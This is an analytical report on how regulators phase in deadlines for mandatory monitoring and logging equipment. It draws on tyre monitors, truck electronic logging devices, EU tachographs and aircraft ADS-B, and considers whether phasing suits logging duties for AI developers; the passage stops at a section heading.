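# Phased compliance deadlines for mandatory monitoring and logging equipment, and whether they suit AI developers

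## What a phased deadline is and why regulators use one

A phased deadline is a legal duty that starts on different dates for different firms, equipment or functions. Governments often set one when they order firms to install monitoring or logging equipment, meaning hardware or software that automatically records what a person, machine or firm does, or where something is. In a typical example from 2005, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) told manufacturers to fit new cars and light trucks with a system that warns the driver when a tyre is underinflated. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Tire Pressure Monitoring Systems; Controls and Displays* (2005) applied the requirement to 20% of each manufacturer's vehicles from October 2005 to August 2006, 70% over the next twelve months, and every vehicle after that.

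Some firms had longer to comply. Manufacturers that built fewer than 5,000 vehicles a year for the US market were exempt from both early stages and had to comply from 1 September 2007. Firms that complete or alter vehicles begun by another company had until September 2008. NHTSA also delayed one requirement for all manufacturers, the light that shows when the monitoring system itself has failed, because they needed time for substantial design changes. Manufacturers could also earn credits by fitting the systems early, or make up a first-stage shortfall in the second stage.

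The tyre rule applied only to new vehicles, so owners of cars already on the road never had to do anything. Those cars were the installed base, meaning all the equipment in use when a rule takes effect. Lawyers call this grandfathering, which means exempting equipment or products already in use from a new rule, temporarily or permanently. The alternative is a retrofit, which means adding required equipment to something already in use. Retrofits tend to cost more per unit because somebody has to take the equipment out of service and work around a design that left no room for the new part.

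Such rules usually have two starting dates, one when the rule takes legal effect and a later one when companies must comply. NHTSA's standard took legal effect on 8 April 2005, but no manufacturer had to comply for another six months. EU law makes the same distinction. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a law's "entry into force" often only begins a transition period, and regulators can enforce a duty from its "application" date.

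### Ways to stage a duty

The simplest method is to require a rising share of output to comply by a series of dates, as in the 20%, 70% and 100% steps for tyre monitors. Regulators can also use a size threshold, a cut-off in a measure such as revenue or staff that decides whether or when a firm must comply. In the Federal Register's *Interactive Data to Improve Financial Reporting* (2009), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered companies to label the figures in their accounts so that software could read them. Companies whose publicly traded shares were worth more than $5 billion had to start with reporting periods ending on or after 15 June 2009. Other large companies followed a year later, and everyone else a year after that. The rule covered reporting and required no recording device, but the SEC explained its reasons for phasing it in at unusual length.

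Regulators can also set deadlines by the age of the equipment. When the US truck-safety regulator, FMCSA (2015), required electronic driving-time recorders, it let carriers keep an older type of recorder for two extra years and exempted vehicles built before model year 2000. Another option is to require simple records first and detailed ones later. The SEC, for example, did not require detailed labels on the footnotes to company accounts until a company's second year under the rule. Deadlines can also depend on a firm's place in the supply chain, because a firm at the end of the chain relies on what its suppliers deliver. NHTSA's extra year for firms that finish other companies' vehicles is an example.

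Lastly, a regulator can use soft enforcement, a period in which the duty applies but breaches bring only warnings or light penalties. The SEC's rule had something close to this, a two-year grace period for legal liability in the new filings, according to Compliance Week. Unlike with a later deadline, records start to accumulate straight away, though a firm that expects no penalty may put little care into them.

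### The reasons regulators give

Cost is the first consideration in most rulemaking. The SEC expected a company's costs to fall after the first year, and it thought a phased start would lead to cheaper software for the small companies whose deadlines came last. These were forecasts, and only data from after a deadline can show whether costs fell.

Installers and suppliers also have limited capacity. If every firm must buy by the same day, orders bunch up just before the deadline, prices rise, and suppliers have few orders afterwards. NHTSA tied the later steps of its schedule to the car industry's model years to reduce the effect on production. Several firms and trade bodies that commented on the SEC's proposal wanted more time so that service providers could prepare. Others thought a firm date that applied to many companies would persuade vendors to invest. Both views can be right, and together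 they support announcing the date early and enforcing it in steps.

A lack of technical standards can also hold up compliance, as it has with the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Firms can meet many of the Act's duties by following a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that brings a presumption of compliance with an EU law. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the EU officially postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, because of delays in producing the standards and in setting up national authorities. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, from Denmark's standards body, Danish Standards, also describes a wish to give companies the standards before the duties begin. This kind of change is an extension, an official postponement of a deadline already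 set. Unlike a phased deadline, an extension benefits firms that waited, because those that prepared for the original date have already spent the money.

Standards also affect interoperability, the ability of different firms' systems to exchange and read each other's records. A firm that buys a logger before there is an agreed format may have to replace it.

The SEC said its third-year date for smaller companies was meant to let them learn from larger ones and spread the first-year cost over a longer period. Compliance has economies of scale because much of its cost is fixed. A firm has to read the rule, choose a product and train somebody, whether it has ten machines or ten thousand. Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, modelled rules that are lighter for small firms and found that, where compliance has such economies of scale, these rules can under certain circumstances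 make some parties better off and nobody worse off. A later date is a weaker and temporary form of the same relief.

US law also encourages agencies to give small firms later deadlines. Under the *Regulatory Flexibility Act* (1980), an agency that proposes a rule with a significant effect on many small firms must discuss alternatives, and the first on the statutory list is different requirements "or timetables" for those firms. The agency must give reasons for rejecting these alternatives, but it need not adopt any. Later dates for small firms are therefore partly a matter of legal routine and do not prove that anyone found small firms to be less risky.

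Regulators can also use the early stages to correct mistakes. The SEC said it would monitor the first two years and adjust the rule if necessary. Phasing also gave the SEC time to prepare its own systems. Foreign companies that used international accounting standards went last partly because the SEC was not ready to accept their filings. An advisory committee had proposed that the SEC start with the 500 largest domestic companies, add the other large ones a year later, and only then decide whether to include the rest. The SEC instead fixed all the dates at the outset, reasoning that a firm schedule would give software makers a reason to invest. This left the SEC less free to act on what it learned, but made the schedule more credible to suppliers. A regulator that keeps the last stage optional should expect less investment in the cheap products that the last group needs.

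Economists who study legal change are more sceptical of delay. *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (Kaplow, 1986) argues that uncertainty about government action resembles other business uncertainty in many respects, and that markets generally handle it more efficiently than government relief does. A firm that counts on relief has less reason to prepare. *Transition Policy* (Kaplow, 2003) compares forms of relief using the example of a harmful product. For the same amount of relief, delay usually does worse than grandfathering, because delay also exempts new investment until the rule takes effect, and firms may hurry to invest before then. Partial but immediate implementation often beats delay too. The last tenth of a reform tends to add little, so applying 90% of it at once loses less than 10% of the net benefit, while a delay that gives firms the same relief loses roughly 10%. Phase-ins,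 which combine partial implementation with delay, fall in between.

NHTSA reasoned similarly when it refused to hold back tyre monitors until the failure light was ready. *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, by the legal economist Steven Shavell, gives some support for grandfathering too. It points out that a firm that complied with the old rule already provides some of the benefit, so the new rule adds only the difference, while the firm still pays the full cost of adjusting. The general case against relief, however, is about losses that a rule shifts from one party to another. If equipment does become cheaper to make, waiting saves resources for society as a whole, and the question becomes how long to wait.

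### Costs that fall with time and costs that fall with production

Some costs fall without any action by the regulator. A logging device may use the same sensors, memory and radio chips as mobile phones, so it gets cheaper as phone makers drive down the price of those parts, even if nobody has bought the device.

Other costs fall only as firms make more units. Wright's law, a pattern Theodore Wright described for aircraft in 1936, holds that unit cost drops by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If the drop is 20% and the 1,000th device costs $1,000, the 2,000th costs $800 and the 4,000th $640, whether reaching those totals takes one year or ten.

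The difference matters for timing. If cost follows Wright's law, delaying everyone for three years leaves the price at $1,000, because nobody builds devices in the meantime. A staged schedule requires some firms, usually large ones, to buy the expensive early units, and small firms then buy at the lower price those orders have produced. Most real equipment probably mixes the two patterns, so a regulator who hears that costs are falling needs to ask how much each contributes.

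### A simple model of how long to wait

Take the time-driven case alone. A rule covers N units, each costs c to install today, and the cost falls continuously at rate r a year. Each year without monitoring does harm h. If everyone installs after T years, the total cost is the installation bill plus the harm done while waiting:

total cost = N × c × e^(−rT) + h × T

Waiting one more year is worthwhile as long as the bill is falling by more than h a year. The bill falls at the rate rcN × e^(−rT), and setting this equal to h gives the best delay:

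T = (1/r) × ln(rcN/h), if rcN exceeds h, and zero otherwise.

If N = 1,000, c = $1,000, r = 0.2 and h = $100,000, then rcN is $200,000, twice the yearly harm h, and the best delay is ln(2)/0.2, or about 3.5 years. If h is $200,000 instead, it equals rcN from the first day, so the best delay is zero.

| Delay | Installation bill | Total cost if h = $100,000 | Total cost if h = $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
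| None | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 2 years | $670,000 | $870,000 | $1,070,000 |
| 3.5 years | $497,000 | $847,000 | $1,197,000 |
| 5 years | $368,000 | $868,000 | $1,368,000 |
| 10 years | $135,000 | $1,135,000 | $2,135,000 |

At the lower level of harm, the best delay saves about 15% compared with acting immediately, and a ten-year delay costs more than no delay. A faster fall in price does not always justify a longer delay. With r = 0.4, the best delay is again about 3.5 years because the price reaches a low level sooner.

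The calculation so far gives one date for everyone, but separate dates can lower the total cost when harm differs between groups. Suppose that large firms own 200 of the 1,000 units but cause $60,000 of the $100,000 yearly harm. Their rcN is $40,000, less than the harm they cause, so they should install at once. For the other 800 units, rcN is $160,000 against harm of $40,000, and the best delay is about 6.9 years. The total cost is $677,000, compared with $847,000 under the best single date.

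The model does not include learning by production, so it cannot show early purchases lowering the price for later buyers. It also leaves out the rush to buy unmonitored equipment before the deadline, limits on installers, interest, running costs, and any gain from having everyone's records in one format. It treats h as known and constant. NHTSA estimated that skipping the first year of the tyre schedule would have meant 24 more deaths and 1,675 more injuries, but regulators of a new technology rarely have accident data good enough for such an estimate. The best delay is also sensitive to h, and doubling h in the example cuts it from three and a half years to none.

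### What AI rules may require firms to record

AI laws and proposals for monitoring and logging cover three things. The first is events in a running AI system: when someone used it, what went in, what came out, and whether a person checked the result. The logging duty in the EU AI Act is of this kind. The second is large training runs, the computing jobs that build new models. The duty to record the compute (processing power), dates and hardware would fall mainly on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models. The third is the location of the specialised chips that supply the compute. Governments that restrict chip exports may want location verification, a technical check that a chip is where its export licence says it is.

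The case for waiting differs sharply among types of monitoring and logging. Event logs are software, which a developer pays to build once and then mainly pays to store, so N in the model is closer to the number of separate systems than to the number of users. Records of training runs would involve few firms, and these already measure their computing closely because it costs them so much. With N that small, rcN is also small, so a delay saves little. A wait of three or four years would also span several generations of models.

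Chips are the closest match to tyre monitors and truck recorders. Each chip is a physical unit with its own cost, and very large numbers are already in use. A rule that covers only new chips would leave the existing ones unchecked for as long as they are worth running.

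## Driving-time recorders in trucks

US freight drivers may generally drive for no more than 11 hours within a 14-hour working day, and must then take 10 hours off. For decades most of them recorded their hours on paper. Since December 2017 nearly all long-distance drivers have had to use an electronic logging device (ELD), which connects to the truck's engine and automatically records when the truck moves. The requirement covered trucks already on the road as well as new ones, so carriers, the companies that run the trucks, had to retrofit many vehicles.

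### What the device records

An ELD takes its data from the engine's control unit, which shows whether the engine is running, whether the truck is moving and how far it has gone. FMCSA requires the device to store the date, time, location, engine hours and mileage, and the identity of the driver, truck and carrier. The device makes an entry when the driver changes status (driving, resting, other work), when the engine starts or stops, and at least once an hour on the road. At a roadside check, the driver sends the file to the inspector by web service and email, or by USB and Bluetooth. Every device must produce the same data set and be able to show the log on a screen or a printout.

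FMCSA did not require live tracking. Inspectors receive positions accurate to about a mile, or about ten miles when the driver is using the truck privately.

An ELD's main limitation is that it cannot detect what a driver does while the truck is parked. The driver still chooses between "off duty", "sleeping" and "on duty, not driving", and can record four hours of loading as rest. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers who own their vehicles, argued that an ELD was therefore hardly better than paper logs. FMCSA answered that its inspectors spent most of their time checking whether driving entries were true, which an ELD would settle. For the other entries, carriers would have to keep up to eight supporting documents per driver per day, such as bills of lading and dispatch records.

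In one of the agency's cases, a driver left Arkansas just before noon on a Saturday to make deliveries in California on Monday morning. The paper log showed 30 hours of driving with the required 10-hour breaks, but the carrier's GPS record showed 34 hours of driving and no stop longer than three hours.

### From a targeted rule to a universal one

A 1988 standard already allowed carriers to use an older type of electronic recorder, the automatic on-board recording device (AOBRD). In April 2010 FMCSA issued a rule under which a carrier whose records showed violations of an hours rule at a rate of 10% or more would have had to fit recorders in all its trucks for two years. FMCSA expected this to affect about 2,800 carriers in the first year and 5,700 in each later year. In February 2011 it proposed extending the requirement to most drivers who kept logs, with three years to comply, and asked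 for views on phasing in the requirement by fleet size.

OOIDA had already sued over the 2010 rule, and on 26 August 2011 a federal appeals court struck it down because FMCSA had not dealt with the harassment of drivers, which a statute required it to do. The worry was that a carrier could use the device to see that a tired driver still had legal hours left and push the driver to use them. The judgment also removed the technical standard that the wider 2011 proposal relied on, so carriers that wanted electronic logs had to return to the 1988 specifications.

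In 2012 Congress passed MAP-21, a transport funding law that ordered FMCSA to require ELDs generally and set compliance at two years after publication of the rule. FMCSA published a new proposal in March 2014 and the final rule on 16 December 2015. This time it prohibited harassment, with a penalty on top of the one for the underlying hours violation. It also required some protection in the device itself. Nobody can shorten the driving time that an ELD has recorded automatically, edits do not erase the original entry, and a driver has to confirm changes that the carrier proposes.

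The court case delayed the programme by several years and ended the only version of the policy that would have started with carriers that had bad records. A few years of data on those carriers would have helped the agency forecast the effect on everyone else.

### The stages

FMCSA divided the transition into three phases. Enforcement officials then softened the start of the second, which makes four periods in practice.

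| Period | Records accepted | Consequence of having no approved recorder |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2016 to 17 December 2017 | Paper, logging software, AOBRD or ELD | None |
| 18 December 2017 to 31 March 2018 | ELD, or an AOBRD installed before 18 December 2017 | Violation noted; a citation only if the state chose |
| 1 April 2018 to 16 December 2019 | Same | Driver ordered off the road |
| After 16 December 2019 | ELD only | Driver ordered off the road |

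The rule had no size threshold. FMCSA said most of the firms it regulates are small businesses, so it proposed no special waiver or exception for them. Several large carriers and two trade bodies, the American Trucking Associations (ATA) and the Truckload Carriers Association, opposed separate dates for different fleet sizes. Most commenters on the two-year period wanted a longer one. YRC, a large carrier, expected that fitting the devices in two years would idle roughly 500 of its trucks every month, and that it would have to teach 700 to 1,000 drivers to use them in the same time. FMCSA replied that Congress had already set the two-year period.

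The older recorders caused more argument. Carriers could keep any AOBRD fitted before the deadline for two more years. ATA and the truckload carriers wanted the grandfathering to last for the life of the truck, and warned that anything less would discourage fleets from investing early. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), which represents roadside inspectors and other enforcement officials, wanted a single three-year deadline with no grandfathering, so that officers would not have to deal with two kinds of device. FMCSA kept the two years, reasoning that a recorder already in use when the rule came out would get four more years, against an estimated service life of five, and that makers could turn many of the old devices into ELDs. A carrier that bought an old-style recorder just before the deadline got only two years out of it. That seems a fair way to treat early adopters, because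 those who had bought before they could know the new standard got the most time.

The inspectors' alliance, CVSA, added the soft enforcement period, which was not in the rule. Lockridge (2017), in *CVSA to Take Phased-In Approach to ELD Mandate*, reported the alliance's announcement that officers would note violations from 18 December 2017, that each jurisdiction would decide whether to issue citations, and that officers would not place drivers out of service for lacking an ELD until 1 April 2018. OOIDA was then lobbying Congress for a delay, at least for smaller carriers. The alliance opposed moving the date, saying carriers had had two full years to prepare. Its own members may also have needed the extra time. At an inspectors' competition that summer, an ELD supplier found that many officials doubted FMCSA would deliver the software for reading the new files on time.

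Trucks older than model year 2000 are permanently exempt. The recorder has to connect to an electronic engine control unit, and FMCSA decided against requiring that connection in older trucks. In 2026 the government confirmed that the exemption will stay (FMCSA, *Secretary Duffy Celebrates One Year of Delivering for American Truckers*, 2026). Drivers of exempt trucks still have to follow the hours rules and keep logs, usually on paper. The exemption also gives carriers a reason to keep or buy old trucks, though the size of that effect is uncertain.

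### Forecast costs and benefits

FMCSA forecast that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. In 2013 dollars, with a 7% discount rate, it valued the safety gains at $572 million a year and the costs at $1,836 million, including $1,032 million for new devices and $790 million for complying with the hours rules more strictly. The rule passed its cost-benefit test only because FMCSA also counted $2,438 million a year in paperwork savings.

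The estimated paperwork savings alone exceed the whole cost of the rule. If that estimate was right for every carrier, they should all have bought ELDs without an order. Many large carriers did, but most small ones waited. The estimate may have been too optimistic for a driver with one truck, who has no clerks to save money on. Paper logs probably also helped some drivers break the limits on their hours. J.B. Hunt, a large carrier that supported the mandate, argued that many opponents had in effect admitted to doing so when they complained that they would drive fewer miles and earn less if a device held them to their hours.

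FMCSA used a lower purchase price for the devices in the final rule than in the 2014 proposal, and explained that it had updated the figure to current prices for equipment that met the new requirements. Commenters had said for years that its estimates were too high. The inspectors' alliance, citing figures from suppliers, said in response to the 2011 proposal that FMCSA had overestimated the cost by at least 50%. The recorder maker Continental pointed to its own $500 model with a built-in printer. A coalition of safety groups said that recorders with printers were selling for less than FMCSA's estimate for one without.

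In its 2014 proposal, FMCSA considered requiring printers, which it thought would add about 40% to the cost of a device. The final rule lets makers choose between a printer and a screen. FMCSA also kept the specification simple so that a supplier could sell a basic ELD with no monthly fee.

None of this shows that the mandate made recorders cheaper, because FMCSA lowered its price estimate two years before anyone had to buy a recorder. Part of the drop probably corrected an estimate that was too high from the start. The rest would reflect a market that large fleets had already built by buying recorders voluntarily. Early price estimates tend to describe the equipment that large customers bought before a basic version existed, so a regulator that uses one to justify a long delay can predictably overstate the price.

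### Hours violations fell and crashes did not

Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller tested the forecast in *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (2021). According to a University of Arkansas summary, they used data on four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between 1 January 2017 and 1 September 2018. Many of the biggest carriers had installed ELDs years before the deadline, so it changed little for them, and eight of these carriers served as the control group (seven, according to a later press account). If violations fall at small carriers but barely change at the large ones, the mandate is the likely cause, because the weather and the economy affect both.

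Compliance improved, especially among independent owner-operators. MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* gives the three researchers' early figures. Before the deadline, independent owner-operators had an intentional hours violation, such as a false log, in 10.6% of inspections. The share fell to 8.0% during soft enforcement and 6.0% once strict enforcement began. At larger carriers, the rate fell only from 0.85% to 0.75%, according to Commercial Carrier Journal's *Crash rates unchanged by ELDs despite increased HOS compliance, study concludes*.

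More than half of the owner-operators' improvement, 2.6 of 4.6 percentage points, came in the three and a half months when drivers without a device might not be fined. This is good evidence that soft enforcement can work when firms know that strict enforcement will soon follow, but it doesn't show what would happen if the soft period had no end date. Some of the later improvement may have come from drivers who were late in buying a device and would have bought one without tougher penalties.

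Crashes and dangerous driving moved in the opposite direction. The table compares weekly averages for roughly the first eight months of 2018 with the same period of 2017.

| Carrier | Crashes | Unsafe-driving violations |
|---|---|---|
| Independent owner-operators | up 11.6% | up 43.4% (from 248 to 356 a week) |
| Two to six trucks | roughly the same pattern | up 18.6% |
| Large carriers | slight fall, not statistically significant | up 6.5% |

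Crashes rose 9% among carriers with 2 to 20 trucks, according to the University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*. The university's summary of the published article gives a smaller increase in unsafe driving for single-truck carriers, 26%, along with a 43% fall in their hours violations.

The researchers think the two changes are connected. Most of these drivers are paid by how much they haul. If a device holds them to a fixed number of hours, they can protect their income by speeding, following more closely or changing lanes more often, none of which the device records. Earlier research links fatal truck crashes much more strongly to unsafe driving than to fatigue, so a small increase in unsafe driving could cancel the safety gain from reduced fatigue.

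The crash figures are the weakest part of the evidence. FMCSA forecast 1,844 fewer crashes a year, but trucks are involved in well over 100,000 recordable crashes annually, so even if the forecast was right, the effect would be hard to see in eight months of data. The rise in crashes could be partly chance, and the researchers say only that small carriers' crashes did not fall and "may have" increased. The data also end five months after strict enforcement began, and drivers and customers may have adjusted since, for example by allowing more time for loading.

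The comparison group is another concern, because very large carriers differ from a person with one truck in many ways and 2018 was an unusually busy year for freight. The researchers adjusted for freight volume, the number of registered carriers and the number of inspections, but they couldn't rule out that small carriers react to a boom differently from large ones. A later study by Miller, Scott and Brent Williams, also summarized by the University of Arkansas, suggests that before the mandate carriers drove more when spot prices (the rates for one-off loads) were high and less when they were low, and that ELDs limited their ability to adjust in this way. So the mandate did restrict working hours, as Scott and his colleagues assumed, but a busy market was also pushing small carriers to drive more just as they were getting the devices.

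Some critics said that fatigue-related crashes would be a better test. Balthrop replied, in Lockridge (2022), *ELD Mandate*, that fatigue is difficult to measure, that all crash counts are noisy, and that traffic violations show more clearly how people are driving. This is reasonable, but it leaves open whether ELDs prevented some fatigue crashes while causing others. According to Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn't reduced crashes, study reveals*, the research arm of OOIDA agreed that ELDs had not improved safety but warned that safety groups might use the study to argue for compulsory speed limiters. FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* reported that the government could not confirm that the mandate had made roads safer.

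Another problem with the compliance figures is that they come from inspections of the logs themselves, and a well-falsified log looks the same as an honest one. Some of the fall in violations may have occurred because drivers' cheating became harder to detect.

### Self-certification and the revoked devices

FMCSA let each manufacturer certify its own ELD. A company registered on the agency's website, declared that its product met the specification, and appeared on the list carriers had to choose from. FMCSA published test procedures but did not require anyone to use them. FedEx, the inspectors' alliance and others asked it to make the tests compulsory. The Ohio Trucking Association objected that a carrier could equip a whole fleet and then learn that the device did not comply. FMCSA responded by adding a procedure for removing noncompliant devices from the list after giving their makers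 a chance to fix them.

Because manufacturers certified their own devices, no testing backlog could delay the 2017 deadline, but almost anyone could enter the market. By May 2026 there were about 1,050 registered devices and more than 250 revoked ones, according to FreightWaves' commentary *79 ELDs revoked since January. 12 more just hit the list* (2026). It describes a bottom tier of $50 phone apps and suppliers with only one registered person. Some of the cheapest devices did not work properly, so low prices did not prove that compliance had become cheap.

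Some recorders were built for cheating. Land Line's *A 'historic' crackdown* describes a video the government released in November 2026, in which a driver phones a supplier to ask for a "new shift" and within seconds has 14 more hours on the clock. Investigators also found suppliers uploading fake logs during a roadside inspection, and logs altered so heavily that trucks appeared to travel at 130 miles an hour. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a driver who fell asleep and killed five people in Terrell, Texas, had been on duty for nearly 48 hours, Commercial Carrier Journal reported.

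The safety board had warned FMCSA in 2024 to tighten its requirements. Removals then rose to 38 devices in 2025, over 80% more than the year before, according to Gallagher (2026) in *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors*. On 1 December 2025 FMCSA announced what it called a complete overhaul of its vetting. Staff would check a supplier's contact details, technical specifications and pictures of the device, compare the application with lists of active and revoked products, and then approve it, ask for more information, send it for further review or refuse it. Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process* noted that the agency gave no timetable. The comparison with earlier products was needed because revoked suppliers had been coming back under slightly different names. FreightWaves' *3 of today's 10 FMCSA-revoked ELDs had already been pulled once* (2026) describes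 a maker that changed "Evo" to "Ev" and registered the next identifier in sequence.

The new vetting still includes no independent test of the device. It also does little about software that many brands share, as Mondaq's *FMCSA Makes Rule Changes Regarding Electronic Logging Devices In Commercial Vehicles* (2026) notes. If FMCSA revokes one brand, the same program can remain on sale under another.

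FMCSA made its largest round of revocations on 12 November 2026, removing 121 devices, while makers withdrew another 12. It had already revoked 60 that year. Based on the May figures, the 121 were more than a tenth of the registered list. Land Line's *ELD reinstated after feds pull over 100 devices from approved list* (2026) reports that FMCSA reinstated one of them within a week without explaining what had been wrong. Carriers using the others have until 12 January 2027 to replace them, and until then their drivers go back to paper logs or logging software. As the Ohio truckers warned, the carrier pays twice, whether or not it knew the device was bad, and the supplier keeps the money.

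ATA now wants independent certification of the recorders. Its plan, published days after the purge, cites an analysis by the inspectors' alliance in which fleets with tampering violations had a reportable crash rate 56% higher than comparison fleets (Lockridge 2026, *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification*). Tampering may not cause the extra crashes, because fleets willing to tamper with logs probably cut other corners, but the correlation is a reason for inspectors to look at these fleets first. The plan also includes automatic checks for impossible distances, a verified US presence for every supplier, and regular reviews after certification (FleetOwner, *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud*).

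A change to the rule is still pending. FMCSA asked for ideas in 2022 and received more than a thousand comments. Its 2026 agenda, summarised in Land Line's *Flurry of rules from FMCSA headed your way?* (2026), gave November 2026 as the date for a formal proposal. The proposal had still not appeared when Land Line reported on it after 18 November. Its contents were unclear, though it might end self-certification.

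### Canada chose testing first

Canada had already tried requiring independent certification. Its ELD mandate, which took effect on 12 June 2021, allowed only certified devices, but three months earlier the list of certified devices was still empty. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Canada to Phase in ELD Mandate Enforcement* (2021) reported that the government had approved only one testing organisation, that each certification took about four to six weeks, and that the number of devices awaiting certification was not public. Updated technical standards had come out as late as October 2020. Most provinces, which enforce the rule, had not yet put it into their own law.

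The government kept the date and announced 12 months of "progressive enforcement", beginning with education and no penalties. It did this because suppliers had not delivered devices in time, whereas the US period of soft enforcement had mostly given carriers and inspectors time to get used to devices already on sale. One supplier estimated that certification would cost $40,000 to $60,000 a device, and that a quarter of devices would need a retest each year for $12,000 to $25,000. Informed estimates at the time were that only 10% to 15% of US suppliers would seek certification.

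Testing in Canada therefore led to a late start and fewer products to choose from. The US got its devices on time but is still removing bad ones nine years after the deadline. A regulator could avoid much of both problems by approving several testers and publishing the final specification well before the compliance date. The two years that Congress set for the US rule might have been enough for a test lasting weeks if the laboratories had been ready at the start.

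### The EU smart tachograph

The European Union has gone furthest in staging a retrofit. Its trucks have long carried tachographs, which record driving time and speed. The current type, the second version of the "smart" tachograph, also logs border crossings by satellite positioning, so inspectors can check how long a foreign haulier has been working in their country. EU Regulation 2020/1054 set the order of replacement by the generation of device already in the truck. New trucks needed the second version from 21 August 2023. Trucks working outside their home country had to replace analogue and early digital recorders by the end of 2024, and the first smart version by August 2025. Vans over 2.5 tonnes in international work followed in July 2026. Trucks that stay in their home country can keep their existing recorders.

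This order put the oldest equipment first, where the gain from replacing it was greatest, and spread out the workshops' work. US trucks from before model year 2000, by contrast, never have to change. However, the EU approach was harder on early compliers. A haulier that bought a new truck between 2019 and 2023 got the most modern recorder available, as the law required, but had to replace it when it was two to six years old.

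The schedule also depended on Galileo, the EU's satellite system, which hauliers did not control. The second version was meant to authenticate Galileo's signals so that a driver could not feed the device a false position. The authentication service was still in its test phase in August 2023, but the European Commission kept the date and allowed a transitional model that could work with the test signal. Approved devices were scarce, and several governments accepted new trucks with the earlier version for some months. Inspectors held back penalties for the first two months of 2025 because many hauliers had not managed to book a retrofit in time. The authentication service became fully operational only in July 2025, so hauliers that met the 2024 deadline had paid for a safeguard they could not yet fully use.

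## Position broadcasting on aircraft

Aircraft owners had almost ten years to fit ADS-B Out, compared with the two years US truckers had to fit their recorders. The equipment broadcasts an aircraft's position to air traffic controllers and other aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published the rule in May 2010 and set a single deadline of 1 January 2020 for all aircraft in most controlled US airspace. The European Union adopted its own version in 2011, left out small aircraft, and later changed its deadlines more than once.

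### What the equipment broadcasts

Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) is automatic because the pilot does nothing, and dependent because the position comes from the aircraft's own GPS receiver. About once a second, the transmitter sends out the aircraft's identity, position, altitude and velocity, which ground stations relay to controllers. Radar updates only every 5 to 12 seconds, and ADS-B also reaches places that radar covers poorly, such as the Gulf of Mexico and parts of Alaska. The rule does not require ADS-B In, the receiver and display that show pilots nearby traffic and weather, so owners had to pay for equipment that mainly helps controllers.

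Anyone with a suitable receiver can pick up an aircraft's position broadcasts, and flight-tracking websites publish them. Owners of business aircraft feared this would enable corporate espionage and extortion. According to the FAA's *ADS-B Progress Report* (2019), a briefing for Congress, the agency planned to offer a first remedy, temporary aircraft addresses, only from the day the mandate took effect.

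Aircraft must broadcast their position around the busiest airports and in most airspace above 10,000 feet. An owner who flies a small plane between rural airstrips may never have to buy the equipment, so the FAA had less need than FMCSA to grandfather older devices.

### Why the FAA chose one date

The FAA turned down requests for earlier, later and staged dates. The pilots' union ALPA and the National Transportation Safety Board wanted the benefits sooner, while FedEx and others wanted a later or more flexible date. Boeing and the main airline associations proposed two phases. Airlines would first use the ADS-B transmitters some already had, then a mandate with a stricter standard would follow once everyone had experience.

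The FAA's *Automatic Dependent Surveillance--Broadcast (ADS-B) Out Performance Requirements To Support Air Traffic Control* (2010) sets out the agency's objections to the older transmitters. They did not separately report how accurate and reliable their positions were, which controllers need to know before they let aircraft fly closer together. About 7,500 aircraft in the US sent some ADS-B data, but only about 1,500 sent enough to be useful. Upgrading an older set would cost around $15,000, and its owner would have to pay again to meet the final standard in 2020. One use of the older equipment looked worthwhile, with benefits of $72 million against costs of $31 million, but the FAA rejected it too because it did not want to encourage equipment that would soon be obsolete, a problem European hauliers had with their tachographs.

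The FAA explains in its *Supporting Statement, Part A*, a paperwork filing with data from April 2025, that it could not use ADS-B effectively as its main tracking system if small operators stayed on a different one. A later deadline for small aircraft would therefore have reduced the value of the equipment on large ones. Truck recorders do not have this problem, because one carrier's device works just as well whether or not other carriers have theirs.

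The single date was hardest to justify for general aviation, which means civil flying other than airline services, from business jets to two-seaters. In the rule's text, reproduced in AVweb's *FAA Final Rule on ADS-B*, the FAA estimated that equipping these aircraft would cost $1.2 billion to $4.5 billion and bring general aviation up to $200 million in benefits. For all users together, its estimates ranged from a net gain of $590 million to a net loss of about $2 billion at a 7% discount rate. The agency expected the mandate to increase demand and competition, which might lower equipment prices for some types of aircraft.

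### The years before anyone could buy

Owners could not use the full ten years because little approved equipment was available for much of that time. The FAA did not approve a manufacturing design until 2012, according to the Transportation Department inspector general's audit *ADS-B Benefits Are Limited Due to a Lack of Advanced Capabilities* (2014). Manufacturers told the auditors that approval of a design and its production could take three to five years. Installing the equipment on a particular aircraft type required another certificate, which often took 18 months or more. In September 2014, more than four years after the rule, compliant equipment was only just becoming available and was in short supply.

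Airlines also had little reason to install ADS-B early, because their aircraft already had weather radar and collision-avoidance systems that gave pilots much the same information as the early ADS-B services. The FAA paid several airlines to take part in trials, which had cost about $49 million by 2014, but only those airlines benefited.

The government was meanwhile paying for a network that few aircraft used. The contractor had finished 634 ground stations by April 2014, and the FAA planned to spend about $90 million a year on the signal. The auditors thought the FAA could save up to $45 million a year by paying for the signal only where controllers and aircraft were ready to use it. The FAA also did not expect enough equipped aircraft for a full test of the system until at least 2018. An earlier deadline for large airlines could have supplied those aircraft sooner, but only if approved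 equipment had been available.

### Prices fell early and installations came late

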